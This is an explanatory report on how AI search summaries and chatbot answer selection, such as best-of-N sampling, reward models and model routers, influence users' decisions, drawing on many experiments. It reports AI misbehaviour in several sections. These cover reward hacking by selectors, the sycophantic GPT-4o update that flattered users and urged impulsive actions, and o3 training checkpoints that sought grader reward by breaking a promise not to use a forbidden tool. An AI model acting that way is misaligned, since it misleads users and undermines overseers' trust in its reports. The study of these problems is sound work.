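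The voice experiment gives better evidence that bias is hard to notice in a single answer. Only 4.9% of people who heard one biased answer reported bias, compared with 40.7% of those who heard six. When one of the six answers favoured the other candidate, the share who reported bias fell to 7.1%, but vote manipulation power was still 50.0%. A selector that usually favoured one side could therefore influence people without many of them noticing.

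### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues ran a similar test. Their 2,004 participants saw mock search pages about debated health issues, with balanced results in random order. Some pages also had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms.

The summaries moved people's attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They had less effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, and only the summaries about harms clearly changed either. Summaries about benefits were more persuasive to people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI.

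Xu and colleagues report the size of each effect as partial eta squared:

variation due to the effect / (variation due to the effect + unexplained variation)

For attitudes, this was 0.052 for the presence of a summary but only 0.004 for its position. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

These figures may understate the effect of position. The test for presence also includes the gap between people who read about benefits and people who read about harms, because their attitudes moved in opposite directions. The effects of presence and position are closer in size when measured in points on the attitude scale. Summaries about harms shifted attitudes by 0.40 on average, and the shift was 0.26 larger at the top of the page than in the middle. If both positions count equally in the average, the shift was about 0.53 at the top and 0.27 in the middle. The difference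 for summaries about benefits was smaller and not significant, so the effect of position remains uncertain.

The experiment also can't show whether people responded to the summary because it was an AI answer or because it was one more piece of one-sided text. A biased article among the results might have had a similar effect.

### Wrong answers about health and cars

In the health-search experiment described earlier, *Can You Tell Me?*, 261 people answered one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain (it doesn't). The researchers made the AI Overview give the wrong answer. The third group saw the same wrong Overview and also had a chat assistant that coached them in judging sources but didn't answer the question.

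| Interface | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten links | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Links and wrong Overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Links, wrong Overview and coach | 52.2% | 42.4% |

People who saw the wrong Overview without a coach were about as confident as people who had only links. The coach group's accuracy didn't differ significantly from the links group's, but it's unclear whether the coach helped. Most people talked to it before they searched, and fewer than half then opened a result.

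The wrong Overview doesn't seem to have swayed people on every question. Eighty-five people had to decide whether melatonin helps with jet lag. It does, and only nine of them got this wrong, though about two-thirds were presumably shown an Overview with the wrong answer. On the two treatments that don't work, only 42% and 33% of people answered correctly.

The other search results may explain the difference. Across the experiment, about 40% of their extracts contained only a "yes" and 19% only a "no". If each question had a similar split, the links contradicted the wrong Overview about melatonin but supported the wrong ones about the other treatments. People may also have already heard that melatonin works, although they reported knowing little about the subject.

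A biased list of results can lower accuracy by a similar amount without an AI answer. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues found in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* that results biased towards incorrect information cut people's accuracy about medical treatments from 43% to 23%, while results biased towards correct information raised it to 65%. The 20-point drop is close to the 23-point gap between the links group and the Overview group, though the two studies had different baselines.

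Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) found in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* that correct snippets helped people make more accurate decisions, while incorrect ones led to more harmful outcomes.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 online workers to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some got links from an experimental search engine, and others got answers from a tool built on GPT-3.5. On four routine comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long.

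The fifth comparison included a Toyota 4Runner. The AI tended to report its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the car look much smaller than it was. Accuracy was 93% with links and 47% with the AI.

Everyone in the AI group chose the car that the tool's answers supported, which was the wrong car for the 27 people who got a wrong answer and the right car for the 24 who got the right one. Nobody asked again about the suspiciously small figure. In the terms of the earlier model, these users had an a_B of 1, though they were not offered a bonus for being right.

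The pages the other group found generally had the right figure, so the result doesn't show that the list format protected them. If every page had repeated the AI's mistake, they might have got it wrong too.

A second experiment suggests that the look of a single answer also matters. When the tool marked the model's low-confidence figures in red, accuracy on the hard comparison was 53%, compared with 26% without marking. More people asked a follow-up question after seeing the red figures.

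### The same material in two formats

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, came closest to changing only the format. They asked 115 people to research a controversial question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. One group used a list of articles, and the others used a GPT-4 chat system, with or without references. For each question, all the systems drew on the same 47 documents, split almost evenly for and against the proposal.

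The opinions people reported barely changed in any group, and the format made no detectable difference to them. The essays leaned towards the writer's original view by about 35 percentage points, whether the writer had used the list or the chat system.

But chat users' searches were more one-sided. Queries that favoured the user's existing view outnumbered those against it by about 15 percentage points in the chat groups, compared with 1.5 points in the list group. Chat users also favoured their own side more when responding to two new articles afterwards. On a five-point scale, they agreed with the article on their side about 1.8 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points for list users. Repeated use might therefore affect opinions in a way that one session can't show.

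Sharma and colleagues then recruited 148 more people to use biased chat systems. When the system favoured the user's view, the imbalance in queries rose to 43 points, and attitudes became slightly more extreme, though that change was only marginally significant. A system that opposed the user's view had little effect on queries or attitudes, but it seemed to make the essays more balanced. People tended to notice the bias only when the system opposed their view.

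Larger trials have found that people can learn as much from a chatbot as from a list of search results. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in trials led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with 2,858 people. People's knowledge of the political issues they researched rose by almost exactly the same amount whether they used the chatbot or internet search. AISI reports that this held even when the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more persuasive. *AI chatbots and political learning* (Taylor and Richey) likewise found no substantial difference between ChatGPT and Google in how much people learned about US crime rates and vaccine safety.

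Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) describes seven experiments with 10,462 people. The results support the theory that people gain shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web links, even when the core facts are the same, because they don't have to find and combine the sources themselves. In one experiment, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing where it came from. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), they found advice written after AI searches less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

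### How much variety people see

Even an accurate answer could narrow what people read. Aral and colleagues audited Google results and found that AI answers were less varied than traditional results in every category of query. But the audit measured only the text shown, and users who get quicker answers may ask about more things.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, tested this with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post in the autumn of 2024. All searched the same archive, but some also got an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five articles. These readers searched 29% more often than the others, and their reading covered the equivalent of 5.55 equally read topics, compared with 4.58. They consumed 69% more information on widely read topics, so they also had more in common with other readers.

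Much of this depends on counting an answer as read whenever it appeared on the screen. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, they found no significant difference in how concentrated each reader's topics were. They also measured topics rather than opinions, so a reader could learn about six issues instead of five and still get only one view of each. The experiment is still good evidence against the idea that an AI answer must narrow people's reading, at least when the list stays on the page.

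### The answer or the bias?

In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The study separately varied whether the information favoured or opposed this voting system and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Biased information strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. Both effects were weaker for people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

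Trust in AI made people less susceptible to the bias here, whereas Xu and colleagues generally found that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. It is therefore hard to predict from someone's trust in AI how easily a biased answer will sway them.

Bias in the results probably sways people more than the format does. Biased lists shift votes and medical decisions about as much as biased single answers do, and when Sharma and colleagues drew on the same balanced material for both formats, people ended up with similar opinions. The format still affects how easily a mistake misleads people. One error can make a single answer wrong, but a list will often include a page that contradicts the error, as the pages about cargo space did.

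The format could also have a modest effect that these experiments missed. With the invented inputs used earlier, people would be about 1.2 times as likely to accept bad advice from one answer as from a list. With about 200 people per group, Epstein and colleagues' first experiment couldn't distinguish 44.1% from 48.7%, so a study of that size could easily miss such an effect. To measure it, researchers would need to put the same error in a single answer and in one or more results of a list, and test far more people.

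## How do developers choose the answer shown, and what does that change?

If the content of an answer sways people more than its format does, the kind of answer developers select matters a great deal. They can select answers by picking among finished ones, by training the model or by deciding which model handles a prompt.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling picks among finished answers in three steps:

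1. The system draws N candidate responses to the same prompt.
2. A reward model scores each one.
3. The system shows the user the candidate with the highest score.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes this as a random search for a high-scoring response. Developers can add the search to almost any model that writes answers, without training that model further.

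Suppose that 20% of the candidate answers about back pain are flawed and that the system draws four of them independently. The same model then gives very different results with different selectors:

| Selector | The user sees a flawed answer if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | all four are flawed | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% |
| Random | the one it happens to pick is flawed | 20% |
| Scores flawed answers highest | at least one of the four is flawed | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% |

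The deferential user in the earlier model accepts 80% of bad answers. If shown a single answer, that user would end up with bad advice 0.13%, 16% or 47% of the time.

The choice of selector matters more when developers draw more candidates. With 16 candidates, the perfect selector would almost never show a flawed answer, while the one that favours flaws would show one 97% of the time.

The perfect selector does so well here only because the candidates are independent. If the model gave bad advice every time on a fifth of prompts and never on the others, even a perfect selector would show flawed answers 20% of the time. Real models fall between these two cases, since they often repeat their mistakes.

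### How far selection can move the answers

Researchers usually measure the effect of selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability of response y in a single draw and q(y) is its probability after selection, then:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)]

The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-N sampling, it has a known limit:

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

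With natural logarithms, the limit is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. The paper gives the example of a model with two equally likely responses, where the divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula keeps growing with N.

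The limit restricts how much selection can change the answers shown, but not whether they get better or worse. If the good and the flawed answer were the only two responses about back pain, the perfect selector would produce a divergence of 0.21 and the one that favours flaws would produce 0.36. Both are well under the limit of 0.64, though the first nearly eliminates bad advice and the second almost triples it.

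Best-of-N is also limited to the responses the system draws, so it can make any response at most N times as likely. If one draw in a thousand recommends surgery, at most four users in a thousand will see that recommendation when N = 4. Training has no such limit, since it can turn a rare response into the usual one.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner gets a higher reward-model score than a fresh single draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because the fresh draw and the N candidates all have the same chance of scoring highest. The maximum is 80% for four candidates and 94% for 16, so quadrupling the number of candidates adds only 14 percentage points.

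### Choosing what keeps people chatting

The clearest public test of answer selection with real users comes from Chai, the role-play app described earlier. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on what users did after each response, rather than on paid ratings. They tried three targets: the user continues the conversation, the user doesn't retry the response, or both. At each turn, the reward model chose which of four candidate responses to show.

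Separate groups of new users, each of at least 10,000 people, got one of these selectors or none for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the group with no selector:

| Target | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of the comparison group were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring that to 13%. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. All three selectors clearly did better than no selector.

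The selector that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back. A developer who looked only at conversation length would have picked it. The company wanted retention, but retention doesn't measure the user's benefit either, since people may return to an app because they enjoy it or because they have trouble staying away.

The reward models in this test had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot whose answers they helped choose. A developer can therefore change what users see with fairly little computing power and without modifying the main model.

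Going from four to eight candidates lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and going from four to 16 lengthened them by about 13.6%. But doubling the number of candidates doubles the computation needed to write them, and users dislike waiting. When Irvine and colleagues added an artificial delay, conversations were 3% shorter with a one-second delay and 6.1% shorter with two seconds. They settled on four candidates as a compromise.

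The size of these effects may not carry over to current assistants. Chai's GPT-J model dates from 2021 and probably produced many poor candidates, so choosing among them helped more than it would with a modern model. The users also wanted entertainment, and a longer role-play isn't evidence of better advice.

Another problem with selecting on retries is that users retry only the errors they notice. Suppose 10% of candidates have an obvious flaw, which users accept one time in ten, and another 10% have a subtle flaw, which they accept nine times in ten. A selector trained on retries might learn to remove the obvious flaws and choose at random among the rest. It would appear successful because the share of users who reject a flawed answer would fall from 10% to 1.1%, but the share who accept one would stay at 10%, because subtle flaws would now make up 11.1% of the answers shown.

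### Replies, joy and clicks

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) at Meta and New York University tested how selecting responses for different user reactions changes a chatbot's behaviour. Using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released to the public, they trained several selectors, each to predict one reaction. Each selector then chose among 20 candidate responses. Crowdworkers compared the chosen responses with BlenderBot's usual ones, and a language model labelled the responses by behaviour.

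| What the selector favoured | Controversial | Unfriendly | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selector | 17% | 9% | – |
| Any reply from the user | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| A reply of at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | +12 points |
| A joyful reply of at least five words | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 points |

Selecting for user replies produced the most controversial messages, possibly because a provoked user is likely to reply again. It also made responses go off topic more often (16%, up from 11.5%), and the crowdworkers didn't like them any better than the originals.

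The percentages seem to come from about 200 responses per selector. If so, chance could explain the rise from 17% to 24.5%, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 24.5% and 8.5%. Both selectors used the same underlying chatbot, so the choice of selector alone made controversial messages almost three times as common.

Relying on overall ratings is risky. Crowdworkers preferred the selector that favoured long replies by the widest margin, yet more of its responses were unfriendly. Selecting for joy avoided the increase in unfriendly responses, but Pang and colleagues acknowledge that reducing controversial messages could also reduce discussion of serious matters such as injustice. If a user asked about back pain, a selector that favoured joyful replies might be less likely to show answers that list the warning signs of a serious illness.

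The researchers ran these tests offline, generating new responses to old conversations. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, used a similar selector in its product. The company emails users a single post that might interest them, and it had always used the post's first few words as the subject line. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried using ChatGPT to produce the subject lines instead.

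ChatGPT's subject lines reduced visits to the site by 6.5%. Telling it to extract an interesting part of the post, instead of writing something new, cut the loss to 2.8%. The company then trained a reward model on clicks to choose between ChatGPT's line and the post's own opening. This turned the loss into a 1% gain in visits, and advertising revenue also rose by 1%. Choosing among three or five ChatGPT lines didn't clearly help further.

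The selector picked the line with more clicks in only about 67% of test pairs. Always choosing the post's own words would probably have been right nearly as often, since they had won in 60% of the data. A fairly weak selector can still be worth using if it replaces the usual option only when the alternative looks better.

In one of Nextdoor's examples, ChatGPT's subject line, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", got only 56% as many clicks as the post's own opening, which broke off just before revealing what the petition was about. Zeng and colleagues think ChatGPT's version sounded like marketing. Another possible explanation is that people had to open the other email to find out. If so, a selector trained on clicks may favour less informative subject lines, because readers who have already learned enough have no reason to click.

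### When the selector is pushed too hard

Conversation length, retries and clicks are proxies for something harder to measure. As a result, a response can earn a high score by exploiting a weakness in the reward model, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

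Larger values of N make it worse. Suppose the selector always recognises the ordinary flaws that affect 20% of candidates, but another 1% contain a flaw that it scores above everything else, such as a confident reference to a study that doesn't exist. The chance of showing a flawed answer first falls and then rises:

| Candidates drawn | Chance of showing a flawed answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 6.0% |
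| 4 | 4.1% |
| 16 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 47.4% |

Choosing among the first few candidates nearly eliminates the ordinary flaws. After that, extra candidates mostly give the system more chances to find the rare flaw that the selector scores highly. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think 64 candidates were better than four.

Even without such a blind spot, a selector can go wrong if its scores contain random errors, because the highest-scoring candidate is then likely to be overrated. For example, if real differences in quality and errors in scoring are equally large, independent and normally distributed, half of the top candidate's apparent lead is error on average. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this pattern in models that control robots, where selection increasingly favoured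 overrated actions as the number of candidates grew.

That paper also tested a softer rule, which picks at random among the high-scoring candidates, favoring those with higher scores. A moderate version improved results, but no single setting worked best for both safety and task success, and the paper calls the benefit modest. Sriraman and Block (2026) propose another variant in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* and prove that it eliminates reward hacking when the aim is to win pairwise comparisons. That aim is only as good as the judgment of whoever compares the answers, and people who can't spot an error may prefer the answer that contains it.

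### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Developers also use reward scores in training to change the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

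The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

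An A/B test is also a form of selection, in which developers compare whole models by users' reactions. OpenAI trained the model partly on what users liked, then tested it partly by whether users liked it. Both steps rewarded agreement, so the second was unlikely to catch a mistake in the first. The experts' doubts were more useful here because the experts judged the model in a different way.

OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. The episode shows that a company can make a popular product worse for its users while the usual measures of satisfaction hold up. It's unclear how many people got worse advice, because OpenAI hasn't published a count.

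### Models that learn what the grader wants

With more training, a model may start to aim for the score directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one example, the prompt contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 4.

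To measure the tendency, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were swapped. After each copy had promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, the researchers gave it a task that required the tool. If the model cared only about what its developers wanted, believing that the grader rewarded dishonesty shouldn't have made it less honest.

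The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the models broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so it might have looked like an improvement on an ordinary honesty test.

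These versions come from a single training run and aren't the o3 that the public used, and the tests involved coding tasks, not requests for advice. But the same thing could happen with a model that learns to score well with a grader that rewards confident, agreeable answers. Best-of-N would then be a weaker safeguard, because the candidates might all have been written to score well with the grader, in which case drawing more of them wouldn't give the selector a better option.

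### Routers and default models

Companies have published little about whether their chatbots compare several complete answers before showing one. Sriraman and Block describe this method, called best-of-N, as widely used, but we can't tell from that which products use it for ordinary chats. It may affect a chatbot's answers even if it isn't used during chats, since developers can train a model on the selected answers. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta did this with Llama 2.

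ChatGPT also often seems to start showing an answer before it could have compared several finished ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 can begin an answer while it is still thinking and add more findings later.

More is known about how developers choose which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router that sent each prompt to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reported that the system included several variants of GPT-5, with smaller versions for speed. The choice of model determined which distribution the answer would come from before any answer was generated.

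In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI presented this as a way to maximise choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* criticised the change, pointing out that the new default was the fastest and cheapest model in the series. Both descriptions can be true, but a menu helps only people who open it and know which questions need more thought.

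Some model selection is still automatic. TechRadar describes a version of the ChatGPT menu that had automatic model selection on by default. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that when people on one of its Pro plans reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically moves them to GPT-5.6 at a medium level of thinking.

The default model can make a real difference to accuracy. In an internal OpenAI test on financial, medical and legal prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers with at least one factual error 62% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, the old default. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol did so 68% less often. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 10% of these answers, Luna would make them in 3.8% and Sol in 3.2%. Switching users from the old default to Luna would then prevent far more errors than moving them from Luna to Sol.

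ChatGPT's default model changes often. GPT-6 began rolling out in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, with GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users and GPT-6 Sol for users on more expensive plans. By 24 November, OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for ordinary chats (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). Someone who asks about back pain every few months may get a different model each time without changing anything.

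Developers also change answers without releasing a new model. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, as Chai's users did. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February, so for more than three weeks, users who chose that setting got less thinking time than OpenAI intended. An update that February made GPT-5.2 Instant more likely to put the most important information first, which could matter for readers who pay most attention to the start of an answer.

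### One rule, millions of conversations

The developer that sets the selection rule can't predict who will get a bad answer, but can predict quite accurately how many people will. If a million people ask about back pain and 20% of candidate answers are flawed, random selection will show a flawed answer to about 200,000 of them, give or take a few hundred. With four candidates per person, a perfect selector would show a flawed answer to about 1,600 people, and a selector that always chose a flawed answer when one was available would show one to about 590,000.

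A selection rule is therefore a policy, like a hospital's rule about which patients to scan, and it is sensible to judge it by its effect on everyone who might send the same prompt. Suppose 1% of people who ask about back pain have a serious condition, and a list of warning signs takes five seconds to read. Any one user is unlikely to need the list. Across a million users, it takes about 1,400 hours to read and reaches 10,000 people who ought to see a doctor, which is roughly eight minutes of everyone's combined reading time for each person who needs it. That seems clearly worthwhile, though the case would be weaker if long lists of warnings made people stop reading them.

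A mistake in a selection rule can reach everyone who asks the question. In a small example, Nextdoor's system chose a subject line for each post once, saved it and sent it to about 600 people on average, without checking later whether it was a good choice. Doctors have habits too, but these vary from doctor to doctor. If one in five recommended bed rest, the others would still give better advice, and patients who compared notes might discover the disagreement.

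A rule for choosing answers could take account of a user's age, past conversations or apparent knowledge of a subject, which might give people with different needs better answers. But mistakes would be harder to notice, because two users who saw different answers couldn't tell whether the rule had adapted to them or the model had happened to generate different responses.

Even with a large audience, the total effect may be small if the choice of answer matters little to each user. But if a change to the selector made just one user in a thousand follow bad advice, it would affect 1,000 people in every million, and no single conversation would reveal it.

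Central control also lets a company correct a mistake quickly. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o, whereas outdated advice about bed rest could persist for years among doctors who had learned it in training. But the company first has to notice the mistake, which requires measuring something other than what the selector already rewards.

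## Would showing more than one answer, or more than one view, help?

A chatbot could show several responses, as a search engine shows several results, so that users don't depend on the selector's choice. It could also describe several views in one response. But several responses may all contain the same mistake, and a response with several views may include one that isn't worth including.

### Two or three passages

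Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the UK. After answering, participants read one, two or three AI-written passages, each naming either the UK or Germany. They then answered three questions about what they had read, without searching elsewhere.

The table covers people whose own answer differed from the one that all or most of the passages gave. It counts how many switched:

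| Passages | Switched to the right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The disagreement made people harder to persuade, but it didn't help them tell which answer was right. They resisted right and wrong majorities about equally often, so a_G and a_B both fell. The counts are small and exclude people who saw one passage of each kind, because they had no majority to follow.

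Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that disagreement between passages improved scores on the three questions, but only after a regression adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right. Without that adjustment, average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. The adjusted benefit was significant with two passages but not with three. Two conflicting passages may be just difficult enough to make people read carefully. With three, some people seem to have counted how many passages gave each answer instead, including one who was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

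The researchers also resampled their data to estimate the effects of more and less accurate models. Showing two passages instead of one raised scores at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%. Showing three lowered them, though the drop shrank to almost nothing as accuracy approached 100%. People who read three passages also thought less of the AI at every accuracy level, so they might start to ignore good answers from an accurate model.

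### Ten answers at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, went further and showed people ten responses from GPT-4. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question under three conditions: one response, ten responses, and ten responses with similar passages in the same colour.

The number of responses had no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Swoopes and colleagues also point out that reading ten responses properly takes more work than reading one. If people didn't report more work, they may not have read closely.

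The interviews are more informative. Several people checked the responses against one another. One saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle and concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, kept getting the same main answer, and said that in such a case "I wouldn't even check Google."

Treating agreement as proof can mislead readers, as the logic puzzle shows. Keira and Clarissa both have brothers. Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so Clarissa has an elder brother. Yet eight of the ten responses that the paper reproduces open by naming Keira, so a reader who trusted the majority would have got the puzzle wrong. Following the reasoning might have revealed that some of these responses contradict themselves.

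Programmers had a similar choice in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can open a separate pane with up to ten suggestions. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use the assistant. The programmers mostly opened the pane when they were unsure how to proceed, and rarely when they already knew what to write. Some took only the parts they needed. One had forgotten how to declare a hash map in Java and copied only the line that did so, and another combined pieces of several suggestions.

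Five others disliked the pane because it added to their mental load, and one of them spent a long time trying to work out how the suggestions differed. Some participants took repetition across the suggestions as a sign that Copilot was confident. One programmer, who had never used a particular networking library, accepted a suggestion after seeing that all the others called the same method.

Programmers can benefit more than most users from seeing alternative answers because they can run the code to find out which works. Someone with back pain can't quickly test two pieces of advice that way.

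### Does position bias come back?

The order of the answers probably still matters when users see more than one. Barke and colleagues saw one programmer study the first suggestion closely and skim the rest, while another believed that the top suggestion must be the closest to what they wanted. In the Nobel experiment, people did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong. Neither study compared the size of this effect with the effect of order in a ranked list.

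This kind of anchoring matters because, in Donahue and colleagues' model, a second option helps people who judge independently but harms those who follow the algorithm's order. An interface with several responses therefore still needs a good selector to choose which ones to show and in what order.

A developer could shuffle the responses for each user. Each reader might still favour whichever came first, but the same response would no longer have the advantage with everyone. Shuffling makes sense when the developer can't tell which response is better. But if the selector picks the better response 90% of the time, shuffling two responses would put the worse one first for 50% of users instead of 10%.

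### Pointing out the disagreements

Readers may do better if the system shows them where the answers differ. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested this in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* with 15 blind and low-vision people, who often rely on AI to describe images and can't check the result by looking. They had up to four minutes per image to report anything unreliable. They heard a single description, a list of nine (three from each of three models), or a combined description with a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed.

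| What people got | False or unverifiable claims found | False alarms | Rated reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| Nine descriptions | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined description and summary | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

People raised more false alarms when they had more descriptions, but the share of their reports that were correct didn't fall. It was 78% with one description, 80% with nine and 88% with the summary. Some false alarms happened because people doubted a detail that only some models had mentioned. One participant rejected a correct claim about Romania on a map for this reason.

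Participants found more errors partly because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. They also knew that their task was to find errors, and Chen and colleagues had picked images likely to cause problems. Even so, 11 of the 15 participants ranked the summary of differences as their favourite format.

These results look better than those of the Nobel experiment, probably because the task was easier in one respect. People only had to notice that the descriptions conflicted to report a doubtful claim. In the Nobel experiment they had to decide which passage was right, and noticing a conflict didn't help them do that.

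Contradictions within a single response can also make people more wary. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 US adults difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

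People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 73% when there was no explanation, and 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself. A contradictory explanation was therefore only slightly less persuasive than none. Kim and colleagues didn't insert the contradictions, so the lower agreement could also be due to the three questions in which they occurred.

Links to sources worked better in one way: among answers without an explanation, they reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The links led to a second view that the model didn't write, and the sources were mostly accurate. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

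### Why a second sample is a weak alternative

All of these designs work only if the responses differ in useful ways. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sent 100 open-ended prompts to each of 25 models, 50 times per prompt. To compare two responses, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, u and v:

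similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. In 79% of cases, the 50 responses that one model gave to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models returned identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

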